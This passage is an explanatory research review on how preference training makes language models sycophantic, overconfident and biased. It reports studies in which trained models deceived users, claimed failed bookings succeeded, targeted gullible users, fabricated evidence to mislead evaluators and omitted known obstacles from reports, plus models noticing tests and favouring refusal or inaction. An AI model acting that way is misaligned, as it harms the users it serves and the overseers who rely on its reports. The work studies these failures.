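Correction still scores higher than agreement with either change alone, so tests of each change separately could easily look acceptable. When the two changes are combined, agreement scores slightly higher, and strong optimisation can magnify that small advantage. The real weights and score gaps are not public.

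The episode is also weak evidence about users' own biases. OpenAI did not report measuring what people believed before and after they talked to the model. The screenshots of ChatGPT endorsing bad ideas don't show how many people became more confident in those ideas.

### A simulation with user approval as the only reward

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a more extreme version of this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. They rated the conversations by the simulated users' reactions, then trained the model to make its replies in the best-rated conversations more likely and those in the worst-rated ones less likely.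 They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

The conversations covered four kinds of use, with about 128,000 opening situations:

- Users told a therapy-style chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as misuse drugs.
- Users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which they could not see.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
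- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

At first, the model could get better feedback from every simulated user by behaving badly. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot encouraged users to give in to their temptations, and the political one agreed with even the most extreme views. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of their trips. Williams and colleagues had chosen situations in which they expected trouble, but they did not expect the model's earlier safety training to fail so quickly.

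They then tried a more realistic mix of users in the therapy setting, in which most rewarded honest advice and only some were easily swayed. Even when just 2% were easily swayed, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main experiment the descriptions implied that these users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that hint.

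The theory of preference training helps explain this. Scores depend on the whole prompt, including whatever it reveals about the user, so agreeing can raise the score with one user but not with another. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that raters share. With user feedback, the person who receives the answer also judges it. Memory features give a model more information about that person, although OpenAI has not reported that GPT-4o singled out particular users.

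Average scores can hide such behaviour. If a model gives harmful replies only to 2% of users, the overall rate of harmful replies rises by at most two percentage points. On test prompts that contain no sign of a vulnerable user, it may not rise at all. Williams and colleagues ran two of the sycophancy tests released by Sharma and colleagues, along with a test for toxic language. The scores often barely changed even for models trained entirely on exploitable users, and with 2% of such users the difference from the original model disappeared. Running a standard sycophancy test on GPT-4o before release would have been better than running none, but it could have missed this kind of harm.

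The attempted repairs had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's test scores. Using another language model to discard harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting it replaced one form of deception with another. The assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to steer users away from booking.

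These results are from 2024 and involved no real users. Williams and colleagues found similar effects in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but they describe the feedback in the harmful-advice setting as unrealistic. Commercial developers also combine user reactions with other rewards. Han and colleagues later found milder effects when they trained Meta's chatbot on predicted heart reactions, but they reported averages, so a small group of users could have fared much worse.

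### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on testers' judgments even when A/B tests looked good. In April, it had given favourable numbers more weight than testers' doubts. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases and fuller announcements of even small updates.

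The remedies in OpenAI's note of 29 April are harder to assess. The company said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several default personalities. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction should discourage flattery that soon becomes irritating, but people can also stay satisfied for years with an assistant that confirms their mistakes. A choice of personalities may equally help users get blunt criticism or avoid criticism altogether.

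OpenAI appears to have broadened its testing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing report published with that model, includes a test of emotional reliance for users under 18, on which Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also revised the Model Spec in late 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses sycophancy among the changes, but he considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which gives a model little guidance in hard cases.

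### How developers measure sycophancy now

In mid-2025 Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's in simulated situations. It was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

Anthropic's regular method is an automated behavioural audit, in which one language model holds test conversations with the model under study and another grades the transcripts. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic also used Petri, a similar auditing tool, to compare its model with other companies' models, and ran a separate sycophancy test on prompts provided by users. The company reported that Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. That is a large relative improvement, but we can't tell from it how often users encounter the behaviour, because an 80% reduction could mean a fall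 from 50% of conversations to 10%, or from 1% to 0.2%.

The developers' own results for 2026 models mostly point the same way:

| Model | Compared with | Developer's finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sycophancy "markedly improved"; overly discouraging replies slightly more common |
| Claude Opus 5 | Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 | Better scores on a variety of alignment measures in the automated audit |
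| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Broadly comparable on user wellbeing |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Better on emotional reliance among users under 18 |

Only the Sonnet 5 row is about sycophancy itself. The slight increase in "wet blanket" replies, Anthropic's term for those that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, matters because a model can become less sycophantic by being needlessly negative. A good test therefore has to include sound ideas as well as bad ones. Anthropic's audit found Opus 5 to be its most aligned model yet, but the audit covers many behaviours, so its overall result can't be used as a sycophancy score. The wellbeing tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's test of emotional reliance measure related but different problems, since a user can depend too much on an assistant even if it never flatters anyone.

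Models may increasingly be pleasing users in a less obvious way, by not mentioning problems. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Mowshowitz, reviews OpenAI findings that the two GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles the behavior of the simulated booking assistant, which hid its failures because users disliked hearing about them. It is not known whether approval in training caused the GPT-6.2 models to do this.

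At least one outside result conflicts with the developers' reports of progress. *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more*, a Russian news article by Vladimir Gubailovsky, describes a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three grew worse, including the tendency to agree with users. Developers usually compare a new model with its predecessor on their own tests, so the conflict may partly reflect differences in the questions and models tested.

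Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 said it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said this more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

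## Fluent, long and confident answers: what raters reward and what readers believe

Length, polish and a confident tone can win approval for an answer, as agreement with the user can, but their effect doesn't depend on what people already believe. A confident tone that misleads raters can also mislead people who read the trained assistant's answers.

### Assertive answers and the errors raters miss

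An early experiment showed how easily tone can make people miss a mistake. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that changed the style. One instruction asked for an authoritative and persuasive answer, another for a cautious and uncertain one. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors and were told to look claims up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the answers more carefully themselves.

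| Style of answer | Factual errors according to the researchers | Factual errors according to crowdworkers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| No style instruction | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Assertive | 24.6% | 2.2% |

Crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, the reverse of what the researchers found. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The 300 answers covered five styles, so each of the researchers' rates is based on about 60 answers at most, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. The researchers also acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased judges. But neither problem easily explains the large gap between their count and the crowdworkers' count of errors in assertive answers.

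Two more groups of crowdworkers rated the answers from 1 to 5, one for overall quality and the other for assertiveness. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether assertiveness made answers seem better or good answers seemed more assertive. In a related experiment, they compared quality scores with ten kinds of error. A refusal to answer lowered the score most, and a factual error lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in answers that belonged to a different prompt. Changing the prompt didn't make those answers less true, so a bad overall impression seems to have affected the crowdworkers' judgment of the facts.

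Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. The models also differed in other ways, so Hosking and colleagues treat this only as preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality. Command 52B received comparable quality scores while sounding humbler, which suggests that developers can at least partly separate assertiveness from quality.

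### Biases in current reward models

Reward models have changed a good deal since 2023, but some of these preferences remain. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent public reward models, all near the top of a standard ranking, and an older one based on the DeBERTa network.

One test of length bias used school mathematics problems, because a correct solution can be short or long. Each problem had a short correct solution (171 words on average), a wrong solution (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is short or padded. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct solution was short, but usually scored it above the wrong one when it was padded. Several newer models did worse with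 the padded version, and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that reward models favor long answers.

The preference for confidence was more uniform. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers and compared the scores. They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong answers. All five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. The ideal ranking allows a mild penalty for hedging a correct answer, but this penalty was often large enough to put a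 wrong answer ahead of a right one.

In a further test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to an answer, noted which label the reward model scored highest, and checked whether that label matched the model's success on the question. The best correlation was only 0.35, and for the DeBERTa model it was about zero. Training a language model on such scores would do little to teach it to use confident wording only for the questions it gets right.

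These reward models score hedged answers lower, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers rated them less favorably. This doesn't prove that the bias came from people, since Fein and colleagues did not study the choices behind the reward models.

### Removing a bias from the scores

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models without retraining them. A reward model first turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and then calculates the score from that list. To find the part of the list that records hedging, the researchers took many answers in two versions, hedged and direct, and subtracted the average list for the direct versions from the average list for the hedged ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p. For any new answer, they remove whatever lies along that direction before calculating the score:

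corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p

The term p · h measures how far the list extends in the direction p, and α sets how much of that component to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it.

In an invented example, each answer is represented by two numbers, and its score is the second number minus half the first. Hedged answers average (4, 2) and direct ones (0, 2), so p is (1, 0). A correct but hedged answer at (4, 3) scores 1, while a wrong but direct answer at (0, 2) scores 2. The correction changes (4, 3) to (0, 3) and leaves (0, 2) unchanged, so the correct answer now scores higher, 3 to 2.

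| Bias | What Fein and colleagues measured | Effect of the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | The older model favoured long answers, several newer ones short answers | Much reduced |
| Hedging | Accuracy 22.6% lower when only the correct answer is hedged | Reduced in all five models |
| Position | Results varied by 2 to 28% with the place of the correct option in a list | Clearly reduced in three models |
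| Agreement with a wrong suggestion | 24 to 63% of questions the model could otherwise judge correctly | Helpful agreement fell as well |
| Style of particular language models | Correlations of up to 0.4 between style and score | Classed as too complex for this method |

Removing the directions for length, hedging and position together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, only from 70.1% to 69.3%. After the hedging correction, every model still scored direct answers higher on questions it had got right, but scored hedged answers higher on questions it had got wrong. The best correction strength varied between models, though. At α = 1, the correlation between confidence labels and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model and fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The second model's confidence direction evidently also contained useful information, which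 the correction removed.

Unwarranted agreement was hard to remove for a similar reason. When a user suggests the right answer, agreeing is correct, so the reward model also uses the numbers that represent agreement to identify good answers. Papadatos and Freedman had reduced sycophancy with a comparable linear method two years earlier, so agreement can be lowered, but it is hard to lower only the unwarranted kind.

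The bias towards style is subtler. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each text was of one language model compared with nine others, and found that rewards rose or fell with this typicality. The correlation averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Training on such a reward could push a model towards a familiar style that raters never consciously chose.

It is still unclear how much of this reaches the finished assistant. In the experiment closest to training, reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, and the length correction raised the accuracy of their choices only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Fein and colleagues did not train language models against the original and the corrected scores. They also used mostly questions with checkable answers, and surface quality probably matters more when answers are hard to check.

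### What readers make of an explanation

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which roughly measures its confidence, but readers normally see only the words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. They used multiple-choice exam questions for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and trivia questions for GPT-4o, and recorded the probability each model gave to its own answer. Then they showed 301 people in the United States the questions with the models' explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

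The researchers compared readers and models on two measures. The calibration gap is the difference in how well their confidence matches accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a reader gives each of ten answers an 80% chance of being right, and five of them are. The reader is 30 points too confident and hasn't distinguished the right answers from the wrong ones. The model might have given its right answers 70% and its wrong ones 40%, but its written answers didn't convey that difference.

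Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence further but did not make the answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they could not have done so, because each model chose its answer before writing the explanation. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's confidence.

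Readers' general overestimate of the models' accuracy is harder to interpret than the effect of length. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions so that the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50 to 63% of them right. People used to chatbots that are usually correct would be overconfident on such a set even if they read every explanation sensibly. The study shows a weakness in readers that training could exploit, but it doesn't show whether training has done so, because it didn't compare models before and after preference-based training.

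DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that RLHF leads models to mislead readers because it rewards the impression of reliability and gives truth no weight. The preprint is a philosophical argument with no experiment. It draws on Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech made without concern for whether it is true. DeVilling points out that a model can mislead even if its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. If it words every reply as "The answer is X", readers will trust the 30 wrong answers in every 100 to which it gave a 70% chance.

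The point about wording is sound, and the hedging penalty that Fein and colleagues measured supports it. The claim about truth goes too far. Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to choose truthful answers, and Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered the score. Raters do reward truth, but less than they should when errors are hard to spot.

### Evaluators before and after training

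The most direct test of whether RLHF makes errors harder to spot is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed people answers from the same model before and after RLHF and counted how often people misjudged them.

In the reading comprehension task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a text of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They saw the text and the argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and no evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which version of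 the model had produced an answer.

The researchers trained the reading model once with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. They had noticed that their evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

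| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it isolates how convincing the mistakes were. Random guessing would give a 50% error rate on the reading task, and evaluators did worse than that when the model was trained with the task-specific reward.

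The evaluators made an effort with both versions of the model. They used the full three minutes on reading comprehension questions with each, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

The evaluators' comments help explain what had changed. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and it sometimes argued for one answer and then the other. The trained version argued consistently, and in one case an evaluator cited its made-up economic statistics as the reason for agreeing. In programming, the trained model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote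 but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was clearer and passed 58.3% of the full set, and the evaluator recognized that it was wrong.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the problem came from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

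### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind the reading experiments. Carroll had also worked with Williams on the simulation in which a chatbot learned to manipulate users. All three critics agree that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the reading experiments show this happening in ordinary RLHF.

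During training, the code cut every text to about 480 tokens. In a check by the critics, GPT-4o rated 86 to 88% of the shortened texts as insufficient to answer the questions. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the text. The language model therefore usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to check it, so training could only improve persuasion. In the critics' rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions.

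The critics then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full text, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not become more accurate, but something else, perhaps the newer model or the reasoning step, must explain part of the difference. The comparison does not support the critics' claim that the missing text explains the whole pattern.

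In the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often cuts texts short. They wrote that they had withheld the text from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. That aim is reasonable, but their paper doesn't mention it, and it isn't a reason to hide most of the text from the model that has to answer.

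The programming result is better supported. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They had enough computing power for only one setting and did not repeat the human evaluations.

The reading experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Training a model against a judge that couldn't see the evidence produced arguments that fooled people who could see it, at least when they had three minutes. That should worry developers whose raters approve long reports or large programs without reading the underlying material. It remains unknown how often standard training has this effect with adequate context and current models.

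### People's estimates of their own work

Polished output can also lead people to overestimate their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on AI and self-assessment, describes two preregistered studies in which 246 and 452 people solved logic problems like those in the American law school admission test, with or without a language model. In the first study, people with the model scored about 3 points above a baseline for the test but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Futurism, a technology news site, mentions what appears to be the same research on ChatGPT users and adds that those who called themselves AI savvy overestimated their performance most.

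*Beyond the Steeper Curve* offers an explanation. People can judge their own ability partly from what they produce, because a beginner's essay usually reads as if a beginner wrote it. An assistant removes that clue by letting a beginner produce work that looks like an expert's. This would be a fluency effect applied to one's own work.

People overestimate themselves without AI too, so a 4-point gap would show that the model made them more overconfident only if it were larger than the gap among people who worked alone. A safer reading is that assistance improved people's performance, but they remained poor at judging how well they did. The studies also don't show whether preference-based training contributed, because an equally capable model without it might have had the same effect.

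### When surface quality is a fair guide

One obvious objection to much of this evidence is that length, fluency and confidence often do go with quality. A complete answer needs more words than an incomplete one, and someone who knows a subject can usually write about it clearly. In Hosking and colleagues' sample, answers in complex language contained fewer factual errors than answers in simple language (18.6% against 25.0% by the researchers' count), and raters liked longer answers only until they became repetitive. Wen and colleagues' evaluators caught mistakes more easily in well-organised code, so readability can also protect the reader. A developer who penalises length may end up with a reward model like the newer ones, which give correct solutions lower scores for being thorough.

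The reply is right about answers that nobody has yet optimised, but training can destroy the correlation between length and accuracy that it relies on. Suppose an assistant gives long answers to half of all questions, and that 70% of its long answers and 50% of its short ones are right. A reader with no time to check should trust the long answers more. Now suppose that raters reward length for the same reason, and training teaches the model to pad every answer without changing what it gets right. Overall accuracy is still 60%, but every answer is now long, so a reader who still expects long answers to be right 70% of the time is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

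Separating the effect of an answer's merit from that of its appearance requires answers in which the two vary independently. Fein and colleagues' mathematics test comes close, because it compares short and long versions of the same correct solution with a wrong one. Adding a long wrong solution would show whether length helps wrong answers as much as right ones. The test would also need long answers with extra reasons and long answers with only padding, since a preference for extra reasons may be justified.

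Researchers could then give the same pairs to hurried raters and to experts with plenty of time and an answer key. If only the hurried raters favour padding, they are using length as a shortcut. If the experts also prefer the version with extra reasons, the reasons have value. To test how training uses these preferences, researchers could tune one copy of a model on each group's choices, give both copies the full material for every question, and have new readers estimate how likely the answers are to be right. If the two copies were equally accurate, but readers trusted the one tuned on hurried choices more than either the other copy or the untuned model, the extra trust would have to come from how its answers were written.

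## Whether tuned models show human judgment biases of their own

An assistant that recommends a medical treatment or advises someone to stay in a job is making a judgment, which may be biased in the same ways as a person's. Researchers test for these biases by giving models tasks that psychologists designed for people. If a tuned model shows a stronger bias than its pretrained version, human approval is not necessarily the cause, because some of these studies used tuning in which no rater compared answers.

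### Laboratory tasks for language models

Most of the tasks come in two versions, one of which contains something that should not affect the answer. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, assembled 30,000 such tests for 30 biases and gave them to 20 models. One pair tests anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate. In the neutral version, the model chooses how much of a resource to allocate to some purpose. In the other version, it first answers whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. It is positive if the model's answer shifts the way people's answers tend to, here towards the anchor, and negative if it shifts the other way.

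Other classic tasks test for these errors:

- The *framing effect* is a change of preference when only the wording changes, such as liking a treatment with a 90% survival rate better than one with a 10% death rate.
- The *decoy effect* occurs when an extra option that nobody should want makes a similar but better option more attractive.
- The *certainty effect* is giving too much weight to a guaranteed outcome compared with a very likely one.
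- *Belief bias* is judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true, when the question was whether the conclusion follows.
- The *conjunction fallacy* is the mistake in the Linda puzzle, where two things together seem likelier than one of them alone.
- *Omission bias* is judging harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing.

A score near zero may mean that the model judges well and so ignores the anchor, or that it barely processes the question and answers almost at random. The second is a real possibility with pretrained models.

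### Stronger biases after tuning

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested models from the GPT-3, Mistral and T5 families for the decoy effect, the certainty effect and belief bias. They found the biases in various models, and more strongly in tuned ones such as Flan-T5, Mistral-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had preference training as well as instruction tuning. Flan-T5 had only instruction tuning, in which a model imitates good answers to many requests, so its stronger biases cannot have come from raters' approval.

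*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. In the first study, the models and 285 people from a representative US sample answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

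The models preferred inaction more than people did. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it required them to act or to carry on as before. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

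The models also leaned towards the word "no". In one study, Cheung and her co-authors adapted everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and asked people and four models both about doing something and about not doing it. Anyone who says yes to one of these questions should normally say no to the other. The average gap between yes and no was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models.

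*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the study that points to tuning as a source of these biases. The study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chat model, and Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chat model had strong omission and yes-no biases, and the other two did not. Centaur's result shows that not all further training produces these biases. The comparison doesn't show which part of chat tuning produces them, since developers usually combine imitation of good answers with preference training. It also covers only one family of models.

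In this work, the chat model showed stronger biases than either ordinary people or the pretrained model. The people sampled were not the raters, though, and the raters' own preferences are unknown.

Maier told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's answers isn't enough to detect or avoid biases like these. One reason is that these biases are mismatches between answers to two different prompts, which raters never see because they compare two answers to the same prompt. For example, if raters choose the cautious "no" in 55% of comparisons however the question is worded, and the base policy says yes and no equally often, training at β = 3 raises the share of "no" to 65% for each wording. If the two answers are independent, the model now contradicts itself by saying no to both wordings 42% of the time, up from 25%.

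### Swapping the tuning data between models

Comparing a model before and after tuning can't show whether tuning created a bias or brought out a tendency the model already had. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate these possibilities with a method they call cross-tuning. They tuned two pretrained models, T5-11B and OLMo-7B, on each of two datasets, Flan and Tulu-2, with three random seeds per combination, producing twelve tuned models. Flan, the usual dataset for T5, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. Tulu-2, the usual dataset for OLMo, consists of conversations between users and an assistant.

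Itzhak and colleagues tested whether a model's biases depend more on its pretraining or its tuning data by comparing versions of T5 and OLMo tuned on Flan and other datasets. They scored each model on 32 biases and measured the distance between the models' sets of scores. Models with the same pretraining were 11% closer together on average than models with different pretraining, while models with the same tuning data were only 4% closer than models with different tuning data. A clustering algorithm that was given only the bias scores split the models into two groups by pretraining, with two exceptions. The pattern was the same in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

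The researchers conclude that biases mainly originate in pretraining and that tuning makes only minor adjustments. The result supports the first claim better than the second. An 11% difference leaves a lot of variation within each group, and distances between tuned models don't show how far each has moved from its pretrained version. For three biases, the paper also gives scores for the two pretrained models and their original tuned versions:

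| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Five of the six pretrained scores are too close to zero to count as a bias, but all six tuned scores are clearly different from zero. Swapping the tuning data shows that pretraining strongly influences the direction of the change. On the certainty effect and on belief bias with valid arguments, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive even after tuning on the other model's data.

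The two papers by Itzhak and his colleagues conflict less than their titles suggest. Tuning can make a bias much stronger, while pretraining strongly influences which biases grow and in which direction. Cheung and colleagues' result for Llama 3.1 fits this account, because a pretrained model with no measurable bias may still have a tendency that tuning brings out.

To save computation, the researchers used a method that approximates full tuning and reduced Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The resulting bias scores correlated only moderately with those of the original tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture, so "pretraining" in the main comparison includes differences in design as well as in training text.

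The experiment did not include training on approval. Models learn to imitate answers from Flan and Tulu-2, and also from ShareGPT, the other dataset used for the Llama 2 and Mistral versions. ShareGPT contains conversations with ChatGPT, so a model trained on it may indirectly pick up habits that ChatGPT acquired from raters. A direct test would measure the same model after instruction tuning and again after preference training. Yao and colleagues ran such a test for sycophancy and got opposite results in two model families, so there is little reason to expect the same result for every bias.

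### Omission bias and yes-no bias in later models

The four assistants that Cheung and colleagues tested are now old, and later studies complicate both of their findings.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend will do so only if the driver says to, and in the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. If a model says the driver should do nothing in both versions, the deer suffers in the first and dies quickly in the second, so the model seems to favor inaction regardless of the outcome.

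Larger models said no to both versions less often. The rate fell from 49% in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 11% in the 70-billion-parameter version, and from 55% to 30% between the smaller and larger versions of Gemma 3. Random answers would give a rate of 25%, so the larger Llama was well below chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of the eight models, 6%, but it said yes to both versions 23% of the time, which is the opposite inconsistency. The average rate was 30% on these dilemmas, which Lee and colleagues had chosen because different moral theories disagreed on them, and 17% on dilemmas drawn at random from the full pool.

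The preference for "no" has changed more. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten frontier models on 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. A model may answer "no" because it rejects the proposal, because it favours the word itself, or because of where the word appears in the list of options. To separate these causes, Huang reversed the question (approve or oppose), changed the order of the options, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

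With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". The word itself accounted for 70 of those points and its position for the other 21. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no gap on the ordinary test, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 42 points. The claim that chat models in general are biased towards "no" is therefore no longer accurate.

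Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the responses. Nearly every response took a clear side, and the decisions largely matched the ratings that the same models gave each option on graded scales. The yes-no bias probably affects people who describe a problem and get a few paragraphs of advice less than it affects software that requests a one-word answer. Huang tested no pretrained versions, so the study can't show whether tuning caused any of these patterns.

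### Two attempts to reduce the biases

*CogBias* (Fan Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. On opinion questions, the models picked the first option 77 to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% by chance. When they compared two items, the order of presentation decided 30 to 66% of their choices. Anchors and similar triggers had a smaller effect, shifting answers by 3 to 8 points on average. The paper attributes the preference for first options to training methods such as RLHF, but it tested only finished models, so its results can't support that explanation.

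Prompts designed to reduce bias made choices much less dependent on an option's position, but slightly lowered accuracy on the anchoring and similar tasks. Much as Fein and colleagues had done with reward models, Huang and colleagues then corrected the models' internal activity during answering, subtracting the direction that separated prompts encouraging a mental shortcut from prompts discouraging it. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%. The correction barely lowered Llama's scores on 25 other tests, but it lowered Qwen's by up to 19 percentage points.

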